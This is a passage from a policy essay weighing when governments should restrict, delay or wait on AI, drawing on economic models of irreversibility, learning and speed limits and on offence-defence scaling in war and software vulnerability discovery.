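A government has a good chance of acting in time with its existing powers when the harm is visible and it can make somebody stop it. A regulator can order a carmaker to recall a faulty car, but it cannot recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. A court can award damages for an epidemic only after people have died. Rinehart's preference for detection over prevention is therefore hard to defend for a weapon that anyone can copy, unless detection comes early enough to prevent the attack.

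Rinehart identifies a drawback that Winter and Bullock play down. When a government keeps its options open, companies do not know which rules they will face. He thinks this helps explain why Meta supports federal legislation on children's apps, since complying with one national law is cheaper than dealing with many state laws and lawsuits. An agency that can redefine which models a law covers creates the same kind of uncertainty. Sponsors of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, probably added a fixed threshold based on cost to reassure small companies about this. Adjustable rules may still be worth having despite the uncertainty they create.

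### Resilience

A government can also prepare by making society harder to damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will work on this. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but think the speed of the change will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacle that institutions put in its way. Some of the industry's strongest critics believe this too, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. People in the opposite camp treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and try to limit the use of AI to protect them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide useful time, but they would use that time to reform institutions.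 If AI finds new drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, for example, they would look for ways to make the trials quicker. Faster trials would also help with defence, because a country that can test drugs quickly can respond sooner to an engineered virus.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected way of managing AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to rely only on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack whether the intruder used a new AI model, an old one or no AI at all. The hospital does not have to predict when attackers will get better tools. Winter and Bullock's plan works only if someone recognises the danger and decides to act, whereas the offline copies are useful even if nobody does.

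Governments that invest in resilience still have to make some predictions. The choice between stockpiling vaccines and strengthening the power grid, for example, depends on which attacks they expect. Resilience measures also have to keep up with new weaknesses. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Some attacks are also much harder to absorb than others. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but a biological attack could kill patients before a vaccine is ready.

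### Acting too soon

A government given new powers might use them against problems that do not exist. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this danger, but answer that most of the measures they propose only gather information or build expertise, and that elected politicians can restrain an overeager agency. Still, Bullock concedes that he cannot promise nobody will abuse the new powers.

Their answer works well for hiring, testing and whistleblower protection, since none of these forbids companies from doing anything. It works less well for conditional rules and adjustable definitions, which allow the limits on companies to change without a new vote in the legislature. Suppose that, in the example above, the new capacity also made the government 30 percentage points more likely to regulate a harmless technology. Four technologies in five are harmless, and each needless rule costs £3 billion, so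 the average loss would be £720 million, slightly more than the £700 million gained by acting in time more often.

More capacity may not lead to better judgement either. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if government agencies adopt AI while their incentives stay the same, they may produce better justifications for their decisions without making better decisions. The same could happen with extra staff and data. An agency that wanted to expand could use its new evaluations to argue for rules it already favoured, and one close to the industry could use them to argue that no rules were needed. Broughel proposes holding agencies accountable for results, which is difficult when the intended result is that a catastrophe doesn't happen.

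### Acting too late

Winter and Bullock think governments should regulate if it becomes clear that an intolerable risk requires it. They recommend conditional rules but do not say in general what evidence should be enough to trigger them. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that deciding when to use the option to regulate is harder than acquiring it. For a technology that favours attackers, governments may have to decide before the evidence is clear, because the first clear evidence could be a successful attack. Winter and Bullock's warning about starting too late therefore applies to restriction as well as preparation.

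The larger the possible harm, the more certain a government has to be that it can still act in time if it waits. Suppose the harm in the earlier example is £100 billion instead of £10 billion and everything else stays the same. Regulating now is then worth £17 billion on average, while waiting with an 80% chance of acting in time is worth about £15.5 billion. Waiting would be better only if that chance were above about 88%, or about 99% if the harm were £1 trillion. These figures assume that the early rule works, and Sandberg found no ban that was fully effective. But they show why radical optionality is less convincing for a weapon that could kill millions than for a tool that makes fraud cheaper.

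So far the United States has little reason for such confidence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the testing office that Winter and Bullock wanted to expand receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. The office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. These problems support Winter and Bullock's claim that capacity takes a long time to build, but they also mean a strategy that depends on it may not be ready when governments need it.

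Legislators may not wait for regulators to build expertise before giving them power over AI models. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three federal proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would also set up a system for testing models, so the regulator's expertise could grow along with its powers. But it might have to make its first decisions before it had hired the people to make them well.

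A temporary limit on releases could allow time to build that expertise. Winter and Bullock regard strict early rules as bad policy, but their reasons apply mainly to rules that restrict research or are hard to change. A short delay before developers publish the weights of their most capable models would leave research and later governments fairly free. It would still have drawbacks, including for defenders who want to run those models on their own computers, and it would achieve little if foreign developers published similar models.

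### Who controls the powers

Flexible powers are quick to use partly because fewer people have to agree. If an agency can change a rule without public comment, for example, it can react faster to a new model, but citizens lose a chance to object. Winter and Bullock accept this tension. They would limit how much authority legislatures hand over, and have Congress and the White House supervise the agencies. They also argue that an unprepared government is the greater threat to democracy, because in a crisis it might see no alternative to taking over AI development in secret.

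White House supervision can create its own problems. ABC News reported that staff at the US testing office had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Critics fear that the administration will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others hope that the testing office will gain influence and money. Elected politicians would oversee the experts, as Winter and Bullock recommend, but the public might learn less about dangerous models. Requiring the testing office to publish its main findings and also report to Congress would reduce that danger.

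Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them to punish its opponents or entrench itself. They think the US government has already misused existing powers in a contract dispute with Anthropic. They suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. But they acknowledge that the classic catastrophes, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon, call for quick and decisive executive action. Their plan is therefore weakest where a technology strongly favours attackers and the government has only days to respond.

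A legislature could fill part of this gap in advance with a narrow conditional rule. The rule could specify which test result counts as an emergency, allow the government to block only the release of the model that produced that result, and end the order after 60 days unless legislators renewed it. Someone would still have to certify the test result. If the president could fire that person at will, the president could invent an emergency to punish a company, or ignore a real one to protect a favoured company.

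## Economic models of restricting, waiting and learning

Waiting is worthwhile only if what a government learns is worth more than what people lose in the meantime. Economists worked out the basic conditions in two papers about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

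Planners often handle uncertainty by replacing unknown quantities with their averages. Henry proved that planners who do this take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk, because the averages leave out their chance to respond to news. A city that spares a forest can still build a road through it if traffic becomes terrible, or leave the trees standing if people come to treasure them. Once the city has cut the forest down, it can't get it back, whatever it learns. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting for news "quasi-option value".

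In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) measure quasi-option value as how much more preserving the land is worth if the planner will learn more before the next decision than if the planner will not. This difference is never negative, because the planner can always ignore new information, but it may be too small to justify waiting. If the immediate benefits of development are large enough, the planner should build at once even though the step is irreversible, as Arrow and Fisher accepted.

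### Policies that are hard to reverse

Arrow, Fisher and Henry were concerned with irreversible damage. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that the cost of a policy may be irreversible too. If a government makes power companies install equipment to clean their smoke, and the pollution then proves harmless, the companies cannot get their money back. This sunk cost is a reason to wait. Pindyck calls the prevention of lasting damage a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act now. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both the sunk cost and the sunk benefit.

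Whether lasting damage or unrecoverable policy costs matter more depends on the numbers. Pindyck reports a result by the economist Charles Kolstad about a pollutant that never disperses. If the government can reverse its policy without loss, then the faster it expects to learn, the less pollution it should allow at the start. If part of the policy's cost cannot be recovered, uncertainty could justify allowing either more or less pollution at the start.

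In Pindyck's basic model, a pollutant builds up and slowly disperses, while the harm from each unit varies randomly over time. The government can pay once to end emissions permanently. The ordinary rule is to act when the expected harm from emitting one more unit equals the cost of preventing it. Pindyck shows that under uncertainty the government should wait until the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the harm becomes less predictable. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the harm, and random changes of about 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the level the ordinary rule requires. If the random changes are about 40% a year, it should wait until the harm is 3.7 times that level.

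Waiting does well in this model because pollution accumulates gradually. A year's delay adds only a year's emissions, whereas acting commits the government to the whole cost of the policy. Pindyck's multiplier is a poor guide to decisions such as whether to publish the weights of a dangerous AI model, where most of the irreversible change happens on the first day.

Even for pollution, some kinds of uncertainty can favour acting sooner. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government that does not know whether the harm from pollution is on a rising or a falling trend. Larger random changes in the harm still make the government wait longer, but if the two possible trends are further apart, it should act sooner on average. So someone who says that a technology's effects are "too uncertain to regulate" needs to say which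 kind of uncertainty they mean.

### A worked example

In this example, the numbers are invented. A new technology would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it would also do damage of 3 in each period. Benefits and damage in the second period count for 0.9 as much as in the first. The government can allow the technology, a decision it cannot reverse, or ban it for the first period and then decide again.

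If the government allows the technology, the average damage in each period is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which leaves a net gain of 0.1. Over both periods, allowing it is worth 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19.

If the government bans the technology, society gains nothing in the first period. Suppose that by the second period the government has learned, just by waiting, whether the technology is harmful. It keeps the ban if the technology is harmful and lifts it if the technology is safe, and the chance that it is safe is 70%. Banning first is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, more than three times as much as allowing the technology. If the government had learned nothing, lifting the ban would have been worth only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The difference, 0.54, is the quasi-option value.

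But the government may be unable to lift a ban even after learning that the technology is safe. Let *s* be the probability of this. Banning first is now worth 0.63(1 − *s*), which is more than 0.19 as long as *s* is below about 0.70. In this example, the ban can be the better choice even when it is more likely than not to become permanent, because the technology is barely worth allowing without further information.

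The next table changes the chance of harm and the amount of damage.

| Chance of harm | Damage in each period if harmful | Worth of allowing | Worth of a ban that never sticks | Ban is better if its chance of sticking is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 0.19 | 0.63 | below 70% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.76 | 0.72 | never low enough |
| 2% | 30 | 0.76 | 0.88 | below 14% |

At a 20% chance of harm, the government should allow the technology even if it could be sure of lifting a ban later. Allowing and banning are equally good at about 21%. Below that, the benefits lost in the first period outweigh the value of the information.

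The technologies in the last two rows do the same damage on average, but the ban does better against the rare and severe harm. When the chance of harm is only 2%, the technology will almost certainly prove safe, so the government can expect to collect the second period's benefits. This supports people who worry about unlikely catastrophes, but only up to a point, because a 14% chance of lock-in is enough to make the ban a mistake. If the damage were 100 instead of 30, allowing the technology would be worth −1.9, and even a permanent ban would be better. The risk that a ban becomes permanent therefore matters a great deal for middling dangers but hardly at all for the worst ones.

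The case for a ban also depends on how much the government learns while it waits. If it learns nothing, the ban is worth at most 0.09 in the original example, and allowing the technology is better. For a ban that never sticks to be the better choice, the chance that waiting reveals the harm, if the technology is harmful, must be only about 19%. For a ban that sticks half the time, it must be about 54%. A government that expects to have trouble repealing a rule therefore has more reason to pay for good research while the rule is in force.

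### Adopting a technology gradually

Governments can also let a technology spread slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI if it might cause a disaster. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology starts to suffer damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

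Let μ be the probability that there will be a disaster, given that none has happened yet. Let λ be the rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is going to be one. As long as nothing goes wrong, people become more confident that the technology is safe, and μ changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, μ falls by 0.8 percentage points in the first year. It reaches about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

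A sector should switch when its gain from the new technology this year exceeds the loss it risks this year by using it. When the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > μλη [O/(r − h) + (D − 1)N/(r − g)].

N and O are the sector's yearly outputs with the new and old technologies, and they grow at rates g and h. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N, and r is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μλ is the chance that the disaster strikes this year, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The brackets contain what a stuck sector would lose, which is all the old technology's future output plus the future damage beyond the new technology's output.

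Acemoglu and Lensman then estimated how quickly the economy should adopt the new technology. They set the probability of disaster at 20%, doubling the median estimate of about 10% for existential risk in a survey of AI experts to include lesser disasters. They assumed that a disaster, if one was coming, would take 20 years to arrive on average and cause damage of one to five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck using it. The discount rate was 4% and the old technology grew by 2% a year. If the new technology grew by 2.6% a year, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully, and if it grew by 3.8%, almost 60 years.

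In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should be slower to adopt a better technology because the damage is assumed to grow along with the technology's abilities. At a discount rate of 4%, a yearly loss that grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of about 71 times its first year's amount. If the loss grows by 3.8% a year, the multiple is 500, so being stuck with the faster-growing technology does far more harm. Faster growth also raises the long-run benefits, but an economy that adopts a few years late still receives most of them.

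This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The figure of 500 is so large because growth is almost as high as the discount rate and continues forever. Faster growth can also speed up adoption in the early years by quickly widening the gap between the new technology and the old. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner. So the argument that rapid progress calls for slower adoption applies to technologies whose damage could exceed everything they produce. Acemoglu and Lensman add that any chance of such large damage justifies a longer delay, even if the average damage is small.

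Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might be among the first to adopt AI because it could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. The government could correct both problems by taxing each sector for the expected damage its companies ignore. The tax would eventually fall to zero only if λ is greater than g, meaning that reassurance about the danger arrives faster than the technology grows. A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which they adopt.

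Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where the technology could do little damage may use it freely, and the others have to wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that whenever companies ignore part of the damage, some sandbox does better than no regulation, and they find that combining a sandbox with a tax does better still. The regulator has to know roughly which uses are dangerous, which the European Union tried to identify when it listed high-risk uses of AI. Dangerous uses are harder to separate out when a tool helps attackers, because a hospital and a criminal gang can use the same model to look for software flaws, and the gang will ignore any rule that tells it to wait.

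### Learning by doing

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. But if people learn mainly by using the technology, a delay may leave them knowing no more than before.

In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann discussed whether people have to develop a resource to learn its value. An oil company off the coast of California has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought that environmental questions could more often be answered without development. Even where development is the only way to learn, they thought a little of it may be enough, since the oil company can start with exploratory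 wells. In Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, the argument for delay can fail altogether if only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, provides new information.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies this distinction to AI. In its two-period model, society first chooses what share *x* of the possible uses to adopt. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up before the second period is also *x*. Society therefore learns nothing unless it adopts some uses, and is certain to learn whether AI is harmful only if it adopts them all.

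In the worked example, the best policy depends heavily on whether people can stop using the technology. Suppose they can, and the chance of harm is 40%. Full adoption then loses an average of 0.2 in the first period, but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. In the 60% of cases where it is safe, people keep using it, which adds an average of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Full adoption is therefore worth 0.34 overall, even though the technology is expected to do more harm than good in any single period. Society should adopt fully as long as the chance of harm is below about 49%, compared with 33% if there were nothing to learn.

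If adoption is irreversible, holding some of it back becomes useful. At a 30% chance of harm, the worth of adopting a share *x* in the first period is

0.1*x* + 0.09 + 0.54*x*(1 − *x*).

The first two terms are the average gain from adopting *x* now and everything later. The last term is the additional gain from learning. With probability 0.3*x*, society discovers the harm in time to avoid a net loss of 2 on the remaining share, 1 − *x*. That loss is multiplied by 0.9 because it falls in the second period. The expression is largest when *x* is about 59%, where it equals 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption now and 0.09 for none.

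In general, the best share is ½ + (*b* − μ*d*)/(2δμ(*d* − *b*)), where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and δ the discount factor of 0.9. Society should adopt fully only if μ is below about 21%, the same threshold as in the worked example, where the government learned by waiting. When almost everyone has adopted, learning a little more is useless because there is hardly any adoption left to hold back. Learning by doing makes more difference to pessimists. If μ is between 33% and about 37%, society should still adopt somewhat less than half of the possible uses as an experiment, even though it expects the technology to do more harm than good. Above that, it should adopt nothing. These figures are derived from the sum that Gans's policymaker maximises, because some of the formulas printed in the January 2024 draft contain sign errors.

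Gans's results favour using a technology in ways that people can stop. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it if criminals start to misuse it, so offering it widely is a fairly safe way to learn, whereas the company cannot withdraw published weights. But stopping does not undo harm already done. If the damage were 30 instead of 3, society should adopt the technology fully only if the chance of harm were below about 6%, even if it could stop later.

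Tests that need no public release can be more valuable than learning by doing. At a 30% chance of harm, waiting for a certain answer from a laboratory is worth 0.63, while the best policy when adoption is irreversible and people learn only by doing is worth 0.28. Gans warns that laboratories are better at finding direct effects than at predicting how people will change their behaviour once a technology is widespread. For example, a laboratory might measure whether a model can write a working computer virus, but not how many criminals will use it or how quickly companies will repair their systems.

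### Speed limits

A regulator may not know whether it will learn more by waiting or by letting people use a technology, and the company that builds it may know things the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works in these conditions. In their model, a company can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. Both kinds of learning take place and can interact, as when a side effect becomes visible only after wide use and a long time. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too keen to go ahead because it receives an outsized share of the gains or does not bear all the harm.

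Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may raise the technology's level in each period and which the regulator adjusts as it learns. For example, a regulator might let AI developers double their training compute once a year. After a year of reassuring tests, it could allow two doublings, and after a year of alarming tests, none. Below the cap, developers pay no tax and can go as slowly as they like.

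The cap is the adoption path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. In the two-period example with irreversible adoption, such a rule would cap adoption at 59% in the first period and remove the cap in the second if no harm had appeared.

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each rule by its worst average result across the kinds of company the regulator might face, not by the worst disaster the technology could cause. The regulator and the company start with the same estimate of the chance that the technology is harmful, but the regulator does not know what the company will learn privately or how far its interests differ from society's. The regulator chooses the rule whose worst average result is best.

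Their first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit gives the best possible guarantee of this kind. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology directly, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The speed limit guarantees at least that much. Under it, the company can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower, and since the company is keener on the technology than society is, any reason good enough for the company to slow down is also good enough for society.

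This reasoning fails if a company moves slowly for reasons unrelated to social harm. For example, a developer might keep a useful product off the market to protect an older one, and the speed limit would not make it release the product sooner.

A tax gives a weaker guarantee than a limit. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper in which learning comes only from developing the technology, describes how a tax can fail to stop a company from developing a dangerous technology. Each month without harm makes the company slightly more optimistic, just enough to make it worth paying the tax and continuing, although a regulator with the same information would stop. If the harm is rare but extreme, as with an engineered pandemic, there may be no limit to how bad the outcome is. A hard quota stops the company however optimistic it has become. Koh and Sanguanmoo call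 this quota a regulatory sandbox. It limits how far a company may develop a technology, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox limits which sectors may use it.

The other theorem concerns whether a regulator will keep to its rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well with every kind of company and better with some. If a rule isn't time-consistent, a company may expect it to change and act accordingly, for instance by rushing ahead in the hope that the regulator will then give way.

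When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is provably the only rule that gives the best guarantee and is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would have no reason to change it later. Adding a subsidy for companies that develop the technology right up to the limit might give an equally good guarantee at the outset. But the subsidy could persuade a company to ignore bad news that only it had seen, so the regulator would later do better to cancel it.

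A time-consistent rule can still suffer from lock-in. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator always wants what is best for society and can raise the cap as soon as it learns that the technology is safe. In the worked example, the government could not lift the ban. If a regulator were likewise unable to raise a speed limit, the cap would stay low after the reason for it had gone, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

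Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, as people develop defences such as vaccines or better safeguards. In this extension, they assume that making a technology safe is harder when it is more advanced. Going slowly then gives people time to develop protection as well as to learn. The regulator allows for this when it sets the cap, and the adaptive speed limit remains the best rule.

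These models don't establish how high a regulator should set the cap. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour speed limits in principle, but they think this call looks premature in hindsight, since people have learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm.

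### Attackers, rivals and enforcement

These models treat harm as a natural process. A dangerous technology causes visible harm at some rate, so a quiet year is evidence that the technology is safe. That evidence is weaker when an intelligent attacker can choose when to strike. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a hacking tool is dangerous, and that a dangerous tool would normally have an 80% chance of leading to a visible attack within a year. After a quiet year, the chance that the tool is dangerous falls to about 8%. But if attackers save their best methods for a war, the chance of a visible attack might be only 20%, and the same quiet year would lower the chance of danger only to about 26%. A regulator that ignored attackers' ability to wait would loosen its limits much too soon.

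An attacker can also do damage with a technology that few companies use, whereas in both Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's, lower adoption means less damage. A criminal with a stolen AI model can attack a hospital whether or not the hospital has adopted AI, and may find it easier if the hospital has not. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), Gans acknowledges that bad actors' choices may increase the harm, but he does not model them. He finds that making people pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance. This finding is less convincing when a terrorist causes the harm, or when the damage far exceeds what the developer could pay.

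Rival states cause a similar problem, since each model has a single society with a single government. In the worked example, a ban reduced the damage to zero. If foreign developers carry on instead, a share *k* of the damage still happens during the ban, while the country that imposed it receives none of the benefits. At a 30% chance of harm, the ban is then worth 0.63 − 1.71*k*, even if it never sticks. It is better than allowing the technology only if *k* is below about 26%. A country that controls most of the supply of a technology might meet that condition, but one that controls little of it probably would not.

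If one country adopts a technology first, others can learn from what happens to it, so each has a reason to let another take the risk. If the technology is a weapon, each also has a reason to hurry, because a country that waits to see the weapon's effects may be attacked with it. None of the models includes both incentives, so none can show whether rival states would move too fast or too slowly.

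Finally, Koh and Sanguanmoo treat the penalty for breaking the speed limit as infinite, so no company ever does. A real penalty is finite, and companies may escape it. If a developer could gain £500 million by secretly exceeding the limit and had a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than £5 billion to deter it. The regulator also has to measure how far the technology has advanced, and counting chips becomes a less reliable way to do this as algorithms improve. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how to monitor and enforce the limit, and who should set it.

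## How well the offence-defence balance can be predicted or measured

A government that waits may not find out whether a technology is harmful, although in many of the economic models it does. European governments had decades before the First World War to work out how machine guns and barbed wire would affect the offence-defence balance. Hiram Maxim built his machine gun in 1884, when American ranchers were already using barbed wire. Yet as Garfinkel and Dafoe recount, most analysts failed to see that these inventions had tilted the balance far towards defence, and years of trench warfare took the states involved by surprise. Many leaders belonged to what The Course Correct calls the "cult of the offensive". They believed that new technology would make wars quick and decisive, so they planned to attack.

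Time alone taught them little. Smaller wars had given some hints, but the full effect became clear only once millions of men were fighting.

Many experts overestimated attackers again in 2022, when they predicted that a sweeping cyber offensive would play a decisive part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Cyberattacks turned out to matter only modestly. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) attributes this to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that a sophisticated attack required, which made it hard to time with an advance on the ground. He adds that AI could remove this labour bottleneck. A government that concluded from Ukraine that cyberattacks hardly matter in war may therefore soon be wrong.

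### New weapons and larger numbers

Some changes are easier to foresee than others. Garfinkel and Dafoe borrow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between the arrival of a new form of force and the growth of an existing one. The dreadnought, a type of battleship that appeared in 1906, was a new form of force, which Britain and Germany then expanded by racing to build more of them.

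The effect of a new kind of weapon depends partly on tactics that nobody has invented yet. Attackers and defenders develop these by trial and error, as they did with the tank, the torpedo and the phishing email, so an analyst predicting the effect has to guess what both sides will learn. The effect of using more of an existing weapon is easier to predict. Someone who knows how a hundred drones fare against a warship can reasonably estimate how two hundred would fare, provided the drones and the tactics stay the same.

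Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to cause both kinds of change. They think prediction is most likely to work for larger drone swarms and faster searches for software flaws, because these mostly add to what armies and hackers already do. They accept that the greatest effect might still come from something unforeseen.

### Attackers first, defenders later

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show why doubling the size of two hostile armies often shifts the balance between attack and defence. Growth on both sides tends to help the attacker when both have few resources, and the defender when both have many. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

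Some definitions of the offence-defence balance accidentally rule out the possibility that it changes with the level of spending. Lynn-Jones once defined it as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million must just overcome $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition allows the ratio to change as the defender spends more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's first model describes an invasion. Suppose a border has ten sectors, each with room for one division per side. The attacker loses two divisions for every one it overcomes, because the defenders fight from cover. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops in as few sectors as will hold them.

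With one division on each side, the defender has a tenth of a division in each sector. The attacker sends its whole division to one sector, loses 0.2 of it and gets 0.8 through. With two divisions each, the attacker strikes two sectors, loses 0.4 of a division in each and gets 1.2 through. Further growth on both sides doesn't help the attacker. With three divisions each, 1.2 still get through, but with four each, only 0.8 does. With five each, the defender has half a division in every sector and nothing gets through. In general, if each side has *k* divisions, *k*(1 − *k*/5) break through, for whole numbers up to five.

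The attacker gains at first by exploiting gaps in the defences along a border, but loses later because the border is finite and the defender eventually covers all of it. In 1940, Germany exploited a gap in France's Maginot Line, which fortified part of the eastern border but did not extend along the border with Belgium, partly because of the expense. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

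The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the model too. The Allies used disinformation to make Germany guard many possible landing sites, then concentrated their troops on five beaches. Their forces there were close to the greatest useful density, and one beach was congested. With far more troops on both sides, Germany could have defended every site it thought plausible. With far fewer, the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve anything. These counterfactuals illustrate the model but don't test it. However, a much more detailed model of ground combat, with several dozen parameters, has produced the same pattern.

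The second model concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender independently finds *D*. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being one that the defender missed, so the attacker can expect

*A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero days. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws. The last column shows how hard the attacker must search to expect a single zero day, relative to the defender's effort.

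| Flaws found by each side | Expected zero days | Effort needed for one zero day, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 11% |
| 50 | 25 | 4% |
| 90 | 9 | 11% |
| 99 | 1 | 101% |
| 100 | 0 | No effort is enough |

The attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws, but the table also shows that the defender gets most of the benefit only after finding nearly all of them. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero days. An attacker who can expect nine has plenty, so a defender who has found 90% of the flaws is not much safer in practice than one who has found 10%.

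The model also helps with an older dispute over whether defenders gain much by looking for flaws. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that they don't, because they rarely find the flaws that attackers have found. He is right if each side finds 10 of the 100 flaws, since they will have only one in common on average. His argument no longer holds if each side finds 90, because they will then have an average of 81 in common.

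Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws and that each extra hour of searching is as productive as the last. They find that relaxing these assumptions does not remove the basic pattern, though it can change how long each phase lasts. If both sides use similar AI models, for example, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. New code helps the attacker, because defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

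A more serious problem is that the defender in the model is safe from a flaw as soon as it finds the flaw. Real defenders also have to write a patch and get people to install it. By late May 2026, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. At that rate, if both sides had found all 100 flaws in the example, the attacker could still use about 86.

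### What the pattern implies for restriction

If attackers' advantage is temporary, a restriction can be temporary too. But a restriction that slows both sides equally may prolong the danger. In the example, a ban that held each side at 10 flaws would leave the attacker with nine zero days while it lasted, whereas better tools would eventually bring that number to zero.

A restriction works better if it slows attackers but lets defenders go ahead. Suppose software has 100 flaws, and defenders get a new tool early and find 50 while attackers can still find only 10. If the two sides find flaws independently, the attacker can expect five zero days, which are flaws the defenders missed. By the time attackers can find 50, defenders have a better tool and find 90, so the attacker again expects five. If both sides had received each tool together, the number would have risen to 25 when each could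 find 50. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview followed this reasoning.

The model does not cover when such a restriction should end. A sunset clause with a fixed date could expire while attackers still had the advantage, or long after they had lost it. A regulator could look instead at how many flaws a new and stronger tool finds in software that defenders have already searched. It could also estimate the total number of flaws by comparing two independent searches. If two teams each find 50 flaws in a program and 25 of them are the same, the program probably has about 100 in total (50 × 50 ÷ 25). Teams that use similar tools will find more of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low, so the regulator would need teams that search in different ways.

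Firefox gives a rough idea of how close defenders were to finding all the flaws in their software in early 2026. Testing with an earlier Claude model had found 22 security flaws in the browser, 14 of them high-severity. According to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview then helped to find 271. If defenders had already found nearly all the flaws, a stronger model should have found only a few more. The comparison is imperfect because nobody disclosed how severe the 271 flaws were.

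Other contests may never reach a phase that favours defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may reach one, but missile defence probably will not. Temporarily restricting a technology that never reaches such a phase would only postpone the problem, unless people used the time to find a different form of protection.

### More than one balance

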